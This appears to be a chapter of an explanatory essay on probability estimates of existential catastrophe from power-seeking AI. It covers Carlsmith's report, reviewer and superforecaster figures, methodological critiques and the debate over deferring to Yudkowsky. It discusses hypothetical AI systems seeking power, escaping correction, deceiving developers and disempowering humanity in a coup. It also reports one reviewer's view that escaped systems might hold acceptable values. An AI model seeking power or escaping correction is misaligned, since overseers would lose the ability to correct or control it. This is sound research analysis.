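Carlsmith did not argue for the first step, that developers will be able to build APS systems by 2070. He gave it 65 per cent, based on his own judgement, expert opinion and recent investigations at Open Philanthropy, and invited readers to substitute their own number. Anyone who adopted his overall estimate of 5 per cent therefore also adopted a timeline based partly on work at Open Philanthropy, which had released Cotra's timeline in 2020. If we assume the first step is true, the probabilities of the other five multiply to about 8 per cent.

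Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the result. It ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. In his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said the views were his own and not the foundation's.

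In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The note gives no reason for the change and no new probabilities for the six steps, so readers cannot check the new estimate as they can the old one.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers agreed to have their reviews published, and an academic economist declined. Four of the twelve were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Six others worked on AI risk or forecasting, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had used Cotra's spreadsheet to reach a forecast of 2030. The remaining two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous.

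The totals below are the reviewers' own, and some differ from the product of their six answers.

| Reviewer | 1. Can build | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1tn damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
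| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
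| Anonymous academic | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is about 3 per cent, not far from Carlsmith's 5. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they are not a sample of expert opinion.

Wallace and the engineer both put the risk at 2 per cent, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. The engineer was 90 per cent sure that someone could, but expected warning shots and repairs to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who saw only their totals could not tell that, if APS systems appeared tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise about tenfold and the engineer's would hardly change.

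The estimates differ most at the third and fifth steps. Thorstad wanted a positive argument that capable systems tend to seek power, and he doubted that people would lose power permanently. His probabilities for those two steps alone make his total 32,000 times lower than it would be with Carlsmith's. There was less disagreement about the sixth step, though Aschenbrenner gave it only 50 per cent because he thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have values close to human ones, and that their values might even be better.

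Some of the agreement in the table may arise because the reviewers had seen Carlsmith's numbers in the draft they were commenting on. Four reviewers gave exactly his 80 per cent for incentives, and Aschenbrenner gave Carlsmith's exact figures for three steps in a row. The reviewers may have changed only the numbers they felt strongly about, so these matches add little support to his estimates.

### The superforecasters' version

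Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later had 21 of them review the report. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the results. The philanthropic FTX Future Fund started the project, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed. The forecasters first answered on their own, using nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. They then moved to a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters added their judgements. All of them could revise their answers a last time in May 2023.

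The forecasters' median for the whole argument was 1 per cent. They gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, with medians of 80, 90 and 58 per cent, which multiply to 42 per cent, twice his 21. But they gave lower probabilities to the later steps, with medians of 25 per cent for a trillion dollars of damage, 5 per cent for humanity then losing power and 40 per cent for that being an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of both the fourth and fifth steps happening at 26 per cent, while their medians imply about 1 per cent.

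Todd's comparison found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than most groups had. But here they expected powerful systems sooner than Carlsmith did, and disagreed with him about whether people could contain the damage. Their record on AI progress is little help in deciding whether to trust them on that question.

They gave an 80 per cent chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then. Both figures could be right because the two definitions differ, though Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap.

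Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. The written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far skill on short-range questions carries over to 2070, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He also thought the sixth step was largely an ethical question, on which he saw less reason to defer. But he accepted that he had to move a little, because if a high estimate from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, a low one had to make him less so. He added that good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which may not show in their written reasons. If so, a reader who updates only on persuasive arguments will miss part of what the forecasters know.

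Publishing the written reviews alongside the numbers exposed a recording error. The data listed one forecaster as answering 0.01 per cent to several questions, but Carlsmith read the review and found that the forecaster had given answers such as "Less than .5%" or none. He corrected the public spreadsheet and disclosed the change.

### Whether multiplying makes the risk look small

Soares thought the six-step format had produced much of Carlsmith's low number. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he points out that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50 per cent, a habit critics call the multi-stage fallacy. Six such steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5 per cent, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5 per cent, which lies between the two, mostly reflected this habit.

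Multiplying is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but people find this hard to do. Suppose the world's institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and a catastrophe happens only if four safeguards all fail. Each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time if the institutions are competent and 90 per cent of the time if they are not. Taken alone, each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and multiplying those chances gives about 6 per cent. The right answer is 33 per cent, because each failure makes it more likely that the institutions are incompetent. The second safeguard has an 82 per cent chance of failing if the first has failed, the third has an 89 per cent chance if the first two have, and the fourth has a 90 per cent chance if the first three have.

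Soares also objected that a list of necessary steps leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by restating the argument in three steps, and by reversing it to consider how humanity might be fine. But in the reversed version humanity survives if *any* step fails, which favours survival. Soares suggested an argument in which survival requires several things: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these would give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Lifland similarly wanted the report to cover how humanity could reach lasting safety, not just how it could avoid each catastrophe.

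Carlsmith had acknowledged the problem in his report and called his estimate a lower bound. In his replies to Soares, he argued that some claims do require many things to be true, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying the probabilities is right in such cases. He thought the AI argument had at least two or three separate parts, since someone must build the systems and people must then fail to control them. He did not believe that most of the risk came from the routes he had left out. He also doubted that survival required all three of Soares's conditions, since humanity might survive with less time or a weaker research culture.

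Carlsmith conceded part of the point about later steps. He was considering a higher probability for the fifth, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage was more likely to be unable to cope. Soares went further and thought that few systems would be powerful enough to do that much damage yet too weak to disempower humanity. He also expected governments to ignore any warning, and cited the weak response to the risk of another pandemic after COVID-19. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the response to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Their disagreement depended partly on how societies respond to warning shots, which they could study without settling the whole argument.

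Other people's answers suggest that the format can lower an estimate but does not determine it. Reviewers using the same six steps reached totals from almost zero to 65 per cent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44 per cent, and his direct estimate was about one and a half times that. Soares's own rough answers gave 77 per cent in three steps and 69 per cent in six. These differences are noticeable but much smaller than the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, which comes mainly from their different beliefs about AI and institutions.

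Carlsmith also suggested a version of the argument with only two parts: the chance that AGI will arrive by 2070, and the chance that the pessimists at MIRI are right. If a reader puts these at 65 and 10 per cent, and takes the pessimists' view to mean a 90 per cent risk, this scenario alone contributes a risk of nearly 6 per cent. That is more than the estimate from Carlsmith's six steps, and the 10 per cent depends entirely on how much the reader trusts a small group of people.

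### Ranges instead of single numbers

Unlike Soares, who thought the six steps made the risk look too low, Alex Bates thought people using them still made it look too high. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who estimated steps much like Carlsmith's but without the 2070 deadline. Their central answers implied a risk of 18.7 per cent. Bates then used a method that three other researchers had used to explain why we see no aliens. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times to get a range of possible risks. His headline figure fell to 1.6 per cent, and about half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 per cent.

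To see how this works, suppose there are three steps, and for each of them half of the experts say 90 per cent and half say 10. The average answer is 50 per cent, and three of those multiply to 12.5 per cent. Random picks give these results instead:

- One time in eight, all three answers are high and the risk is 73 per cent.
- Three times in eight, two are high and the risk is 8 per cent.
- Three times in eight, one is high and the risk is 0.9 per cent.
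- One time in eight, none is high and the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Half of the results are below 1 per cent, because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. The ordinary average is still 12.5 per cent. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few very high values and is about 3 per cent here.

A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* distinguished Bates's claim about the spread of risks from his use of the geometric mean to summarise it. The problem is the geometric mean. In the example, a one-in-eight chance of being in a world with a 73 per cent risk adds 9 percentage points to the overall risk, however safe the other worlds are. Anyone betting on the outcome or deciding how much to spend on preventing it should use the ordinary average. Bates allowed that readers could "argue the toss" over whether 1.6 per cent represents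 fair betting odds, and he cared more about the spread.

Picking each answer separately also ignores how each expert's answers are related. Kokotajlo was pessimistic at almost every step, but random picking might combine his view of one step with Thorstad's view of the next, and neither would accept the result. If the same half of the experts in the example say 90 per cent at every step, half believe the risk is 73 per cent and half believe it is 0.1 per cent. The average is then 36.5 per cent, almost three times the earlier figure. Bates's method therefore has the problem that Soares raised.

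The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. The reviewers disagreed most about two steps, one of which was whether an AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower most of humanity. The superforecasters gave that step their lowest figure, and it was one of the questions that best separated Bates's low-risk worlds from the dangerous ones. Narrowing the disagreement about it would improve the estimate more than recalculating the average would.

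### Selected people and selected arguments

Carlsmith had another reason to distrust his estimate. He wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and that he was too, since he had chosen to work on it. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it difficult.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) extend the worry to most people who produce such estimates. People often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They argue that in the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. The forecasting and effective altruism communities overlap, and people who fear AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

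Arguments may go through the same selection. Someone who finds a case for catastrophe convincing may spend years improving it, while someone who finds it weak usually moves on without writing a rebuttal. A newcomer who has read ten arguments for high risk and two against cannot tell from the count which side is stronger. If people searched five times as hard for arguments for high risk, she would expect a ratio of five to one even if both sides had equally good cases.

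A selected group's arguments can still be right, and selection can also lower risk estimates, for instance when people who build AI for a living prefer not to dwell on its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but readers who want to correct an estimate need to know the reasons it could be too low as well as too high.

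Paying for criticism is a partial remedy, because it produces rebuttals that would otherwise not be written. Open Philanthropy did this, and seven of its twelve reviewers and the superforecasters gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5 per cent. But the foundation also employed Carlsmith and chose the reviewers, and critics already suspected it of putting social pressure on its staff. Rebuttals also do not necessarily change anyone's mind, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate, moving further from most of the reviews.

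### Whether governments can use the number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on estimates like Carlsmith's, though not to researchers making them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept. They see three ways of supporting a probability, and think all three fail for extinction from AI. Insurers can count past accidents, but nothing like AI extinction has happened before. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but no comparable theory predicts technology and politics. The third way is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

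A good track record would not justify such judgements either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But such events are so rare that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting deaths caused by AI so far would not help, because there are too few for a reliable trend and any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

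Policymakers may also misread the figures. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a techno-optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

Splitting the estimate into steps partly answers this. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and Carlsmith did so at length. An official can read why he gave the third step 40 per cent and what Thorstad said against it. But that 40 per cent, like most of his other probabilities, is a judgement without data or a tested theory to support it. The steps make disagreements easier to locate, but they don't make any of the numbers more reliable.

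Carlsmith defended using numbers anyway by arguing that people who can influence the future bet on it through their actions, whether or not they state the odds. A government that ignores the risk because no one can measure it has in effect treated it as small. He also thought that a rough percentage was easier to argue with than a phrase like "significant risk". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also work if the risk turned out to be high. The reader is right that uncertainty about the risk undermines confident claims that it is low as much as claims that it is high.

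Another reader pointed out that officials choosing a policy need to know how much it would change the risk, which even an accurate p(doom) does not measure. For asteroids, one can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then subtract the effect of acting. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Carlsmith's figures for the fourth and fifth steps also already allow for people responding to earlier accidents with regulation and repairs. If officials took his 5 per cent estimate as a reason to do nothing, the risk would therefore be higher than he estimated.

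## The dispute over deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky

Carlsmith's two-part version of his argument showed that an estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on how much a reader trusts the pessimists at MIRI. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop the case that AI could kill everyone. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that this was now almost certain and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". The essay frightened many newcomers to the field, who had to decide how much his opinion should change theirs.

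### When to trust an expert

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layman can rationally believe something because he has good reason to think that experts have good reasons to believe it. Hardwig believed on this basis that relativity is correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the papers that support it. He also argued that it is sometimes irrational for a layman to think for himself, because someone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layman can ask a second expert about the first, but then he relies on the second. Hardwig thought that even a layman who picks one of the weaker experts will usually do better than one who trusts himself.

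This assumes that long study makes people more accurate. Hardwig defined an expert as someone who has carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry, and he claimed that experts are less likely to be wrong only where such an inquiry is a good way to find the answer. It has proved to be a good way in physics, but no one knows whether twenty years of thinking about extinction from AI improves a person's estimate of its probability.

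Hardwig said little about what to do when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compared a novice facing such a disagreement to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman suggested that the novice consider how well each expert argues and answers the other, whether other experts agree, what people qualified to judge them think, what interests or biases they have, and their track records.

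A track record is appealing because checking it can take little technical knowledge. Someone who cannot follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. But a track record helps only if the time for the predictions has passed and a novice can tell whether they came true. Goldman also defined expertise more strictly than Hardwig did, requiring an expert to have many true beliefs about a subject and be able to answer new questions about it correctly. Yudkowsky clearly meets Hardwig's definition, but no one can yet tell who meets Goldman's for AI risk.

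Someone who cannot tell which expert is best could give weight to all of them. Gregory Lewis defended this approach in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), arguing that on almost every question people should treat their own opinion as one among many. *Epistemic deference*, a note on Issa Rice's personal website, points out that a person can be deferential without being modest, by following one thinker instead of averaging the views of the people around her. Lewis's approach works best if informed people are easy to identify and have reached their views separately. AI safety researchers are a difficult case, because many of them joined the field because they were worried about AI and learned the arguments from the same few writers.

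Yudkowsky attacked modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He agreed that people should not expect to beat the stock market, where anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. But he thought experts could go on being wrong where nobody gains by correcting them. For example, he believed the Bank of Japan had been creating too little money and that its governors had no personal stake in getting the policy right. He thought an outsider who understood this could reasonably side with the bank's critics. The argument depends on the outsider being able to recognise a failing institution, which cranks also believe they can do. It doesn't support simply deferring to Yudkowsky, since he was urging readers to use their own judgement.

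### Garfinkel's case against extra weight

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was one of the reviewers whose estimates were much lower than Carlsmith's. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), he urged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments but to give his estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He feared that exaggerated estimates would lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious, and make their community look like a cult.

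The choice of weights can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose nine researchers put the risk at 5 per cent and Yudkowsky puts it at 99 per cent. A reader who weights all ten equally gets an average of about 14 per cent, while one who gives Yudkowsky half the total weight gets 52 per cent.

Garfinkel supported his case with examples from Yudkowsky's past, including two predictions that had clearly failed. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to extinction unless superintelligent AI came first. Garfinkel understood this fear to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build AGI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010,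 and the institute began work on a new programming language, Flare, to help.

Garfinkel accepted that it might be unfair to bring up the nanotechnology essay, since Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote it. He mentioned it because the view it expressed closely resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

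Another example came from a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. One of his reasons was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, which suggested that a mind might need little code. Garfinkel replied that a short program could still need enormous computing power. Hanson had emphasized computing power and data more, and progress since has required huge amounts of both. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel considered a dead end.

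The remaining examples depend more on what the reader thinks of the arguments for AI risk. Yudkowsky recalled putting the probability of doom at about 50 per cent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought this far too high, because the case for doom at the time relied on a sudden jump in AI capability that many researchers later doubted. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on coherence arguments, which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. He complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of this mixed record. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel remembered him as mainly regretting that he had overlooked how hard it would be to make AI safe.

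A novice can see that nanotechnology did not transform the world by 2010. But judging whether a theorem about choice is relevant to AI takes some expertise, and she was consulting the track record because she lacks it. That leaves her with two clear failures, both forecasts made more than twenty years before Garfinkel wrote, and a third forecast that looks poor.

Garfinkel had also openly cherry-picked the examples. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred predictions with 90 per cent confidence will get about ten wrong, so a critic could easily find six failures. Garfinkel thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky's admirers already knew his successes, and Yudkowsky often drew attention to them himself.

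After a long discussion, Garfinkel published a list of what he would change about his post. He admitted that he had not properly defended his main claim, that Yudkowsky deserved no extra weight. To do so, he needed to compare the bad predictions with the obvious reasons to trust Yudkowsky, such as his having thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone. He would now either make that comparison or present the post only as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining how he had found the examples. He had read old essays and mailing lists a few years earlier, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and later written down the cases that came to mind first. He thought he might drop the coherence example because commenters had suggested a more favourable reading of it.

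Garfinkel still believed that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public, and that Yudkowsky's showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One critic had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age decide that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to prevent it.

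Garfinkel's examples support the charge that Yudkowsky is overconfident better than they support the claim that his views deserve no more weight than his peers'. Garfinkel would have needed to examine the peers' records too to support the second claim, and he did not. He also made no claim about the quality of his own record.

### Original ideas and accurate probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, agreed that many people overrated Yudkowsky's views but thought Garfinkel's conclusion was plainly false. He argued that most researchers have no embarrassing record because they have never made a large claim about anything new, whereas people who break new ground will make some bad predictions and so have a mixed track record. He would rather defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's. He also thought that hindsight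 makes the arguments for AI risk look obvious, and that Yudkowsky's critics underestimated how badly they would have done in his place.

Ngo argued that deferring to someone is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. There are too many ideas to examine them all, and a person who has found important ones before is a good guide to which ones to examine. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident and that readers should correct for it.

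Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker does not make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. He argued that their community already took AI risk seriously and now had to work out whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5 or 99 per cent, and that originality was little help with that. As an example, he later said that the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory may have been brave or perceptive, but is not necessarily the best judge of whether the theory is true. Pioneers may be attached to an idea, or may have accepted it early because they were too easily convinced. People who first resisted the idea and later accepted it, as Holden Karnofsky did with AI risk, have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel still thought pioneers deserved somewhat more deference, other things being equal.

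Ngo also noted that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. This evidence is weaker than Ngo suggests if many of them moved because they trusted Yudkowsky. Their agreement would then partly repeat Yudkowsky's own opinion, like the ten colleagues who drew on two original sources.

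He had a stronger argument about how people report their beliefs. Yudkowsky may state his independent impression, while more cautious researchers state their all-things-considered view. If two researchers' own analysis gives a 90 per cent risk in a field where most people say 10, one might report 90 while the other moves most of the way towards her colleagues and reports 20. If the colleagues are right, she looks better calibrated, but she has told them much less about her own analysis. A community that ranks people by such figures will reward those who repeat the consensus. This may explain part of Yudkowsky's apparent overconfidence, but hardly all of it, because he seems to have acted on his early forecasts by building an institute around them.

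### Whether the exact probability changes what people do

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo's view suited researchers, who need new ideas, but not people who have to make decisions now. His example was a funder choosing between work on AI and work to prevent engineered pandemics. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. If that is right, preventing extinction by a pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, because AI destroys the rest. If the probability is below 50 per cent, preventing such an extinction matters in more than half of worlds. The value of a grant for pandemic work therefore differs by a factor of about 5,000 between the two estimates. Shah later became less sure that Yudkowsky had meant 99.99 per cent.

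Ngo answered with a calculation about an organisation that would be valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims were true. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the chance of that at 90 per cent and everyone else puts it at 10. A reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then give it 30 per cent of the weight and everyone else's figure 70 per cent. The result is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or 20.5 per cent. That is only about twice the figure she would get by ignoring him, and estimates of what a grant will achieve are often uncertain by more than a factor of two.

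Shah called this a crazy way to compare grants. The calculation includes how likely the claims are to be true but not how much the organisation would achieve if they were. Two people could agree on every probability and still differ by a factor of a thousand on how useful a project would be.

Ngo then said that he did not want to average probabilities at all. A month later, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo 2022) set out a full account of deference. The person deferring should first work out the plan that follows from each worldview, meaning a broad set of beliefs such as one thinker's picture of AI. She then combines the plans, for example by dividing her budget among the worldviews according to how useful she expects following each one to be.

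He illustrated this with a student deciding whether to apply to MIT, when applying takes 1 unit of effort. One adviser thinks she would probably get in and regret going, giving her a 90 per cent chance and valuing a place at −2. Another thinks she would love it there but has almost no chance, giving her a 2 per cent chance and valuing a place at 10, for an expected gain of only 0.2. Neither thinks applying is worth the effort. If she averages their probabilities and their values separately, she gets a 46 per cent chance of a place worth 4. That is an expected gain of 1.84, which is more than the effort of applying, so she applies against the advice of both.

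She could avoid this by averaging only the advisers' final verdicts, but Ngo thought that would often fail too. Different worldviews may have no common unit of value, and one with astronomically high stakes could outweigh all the others. He also worried about people deferring to one another in circles. He thought people would have more reason to develop their own views if they drew advice from each worldview instead of averaging the worldviews' probabilities.

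Under this approach an overconfident thinker can still deserve a lot of influence, because someone who gives nanotechnology a 90 per cent chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend much the same work as someone who gives it 50 per cent. Accurate predictions also do not guarantee useful advice. Ngo imagined a forecaster who foresees the importance of computing power but believes that nobody can change the future.

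Shah thought the approach was reasonable but that the weights still mattered. Cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget to other worldviews. Ngo expected different decisions to be important to different worldviews, so each could concede the ones that were unimportant to it. Shah replied that money and time would be useful to all of them, and giving more to one leaves less for the others.

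Shah and Ngo also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ideally, both would have looked at how well a thinker's past advice worked, or would have worked. Shah thought this was the best guide to the value of future advice but very hard to assess, rating it 1 out of 10 for ease. He gave stated beliefs 5 out of 10, since an outsider can collect and check them, as Garfinkel had. Ngo thought past advice was easier to judge than Shah did, at least in Yudkowsky's case. He said the main effect of Yudkowsky's advice had been to get people started on technical AI safety work much earlier, and he thought Shah would agree that this was good. Ngo preferred to ask whether a thinker's past beliefs had pointed in the right direction, even if the probabilities were wrong.

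Ngo's method works best for a foundation that can divide its money among many projects. It is less useful to someone choosing a career, or to an official who needs to say how likely a catastrophe is. Ngo suggested giving each worldview more weight in the kinds of decision that matter most according to that worldview, but he conceded that the details quickly get complicated. He offered no way to combine the worldviews into a single p(doom), because he thought people should combine plans rather than risk estimates.

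### Christiano's answer to the arguments

*Evaluating expertise*, a guide to choosing experts, distinguishes between checking how accurate someone's predictions have been and examining how the person reasons. Garfinkel had mostly checked Yudkowsky's predictions. Within days of Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano examined Yudkowsky's reasoning in a reply to Yudkowsky's latest essay, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Garfinkel and Ngo both recommended Christiano's reply as more useful.

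Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that it might do so in a sudden coup, and that there might be no clear warning. Readers who had dismissed these ideas as Yudkowsky's eccentricities could see that one of his main critics shared them.

The two men also agreed that developers must make an AI safe before it becomes powerful enough to take over, because they may not get a second chance. Christiano accused Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that developers can learn nothing from earlier failures. He thought they could learn a great deal by studying deception and other faults in weaker systems. He was more worried that companies could build profitable products without solving the problem, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

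Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about comparisons with evolution. Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to natural selection, while Christiano preferred the comparison to animal breeding, because developers can choose which behaviour to reward. He thought that if people had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would probably have turned out that way, at least up to the abilities of people today. Careful breeding might eventually fail, he thought, but only at abilities far beyond those.

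Christiano also questioned how much Yudkowsky had learned from his own work. MIRI had failed to find a formula for making an AI accept correction, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the idea was unworkable. Christiano replied that MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure was weak evidence against the idea. He saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky at all on what a successful plan for surviving AI would look like.

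Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so a novice who reads the list will learn where two experts differ, but not always who is right. The list still helps her more than a probability from each expert would, because she can pick one point, such as whether weaker systems can teach developers anything useful, and look for evidence on it.

Christiano proposed a test for the points that rested on intuition. If the previous twenty years had supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, Yudkowsky should be able to predict future events better than people who did not share it. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose, or to suggest questions himself, and expected to do slightly better. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions gave him no advantage, people should doubt that events had ever supported them.

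Ngo thought such a test would be difficult to arrange. In the comments on his *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, he explained that Yudkowsky makes predictions at a different level of abstraction. Yudkowsky may have no firm view on any particular feature of future AI, yet predict that no combination of those features will make it safe. If so, AI could develop for years without proving him right or wrong. That would explain why he made few testable predictions, but it would leave outsiders with little reason to share his confidence.

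One reader had privately listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky before Christiano published his. The two lists shared eleven points, including doubts about sudden jumps in capability and about whether researchers could learn from early failures. Because the reader had written his list first, the overlap was better evidence than if he had only endorsed Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. Another commenter blamed Yudkowsky's manner, saying that many readers had come away from his essays thinking they should keep quiet even if they believed they had a solution.

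### Why people deferred at all

In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on decision theory at MIRI, called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, but thought that deferring to him had done harm. Benson-Tilsen argued that researchers had followed Yudkowsky into technical work and put too little effort into persuading the world not to build AGI, and that they all made this mistake because they had relied on the same person's judgement.

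In 2016, when people asked Benson-Tilsen why he worked on decision theory, he would explain how it might help to control an AI's values. That was true, but he wished he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that and it seems interesting". Others could then have questioned Yudkowsky's reasons instead of arguing with what looked like a consensus. He saw the same problem in the belief that AGI would arrive within a decade, which much of the field was planning around. He suspected many people held that belief because everyone else seemed to.

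Wei Dai, who had written about decision theory and AI risk for many years, disputed the praise. He thought Yudkowsky had made several serious mistakes:

- He set out to build safe superintelligence first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to join the race.
- He believed that a small team could win the race even while taking on the extra work of making AI safe.
- He expected hard problems to yield too quickly, including problems in decision theory that remain unsolved.
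- He wrote so confidently that readers deferred to him too much, and he did not clearly discourage them.
- He concentrated on AI systems seizing control and neglected other ways that AI could lead to disaster.

Dai said these mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had written posts arguing against them. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but worse at choosing a strategy, and that people had mistaken the first skill for the second. Benson-Tilsen thought the background work was strong evidence of strategic skill, and that a thinker could be both the best available and overrated.

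Garfinkel, by contrast, had pointed out that Yudkowsky did not ask people to defer to him, had published his reasoning at great length, and had often warned against too much deference. Readers could still have been persuaded more by his confident tone than by his warnings.

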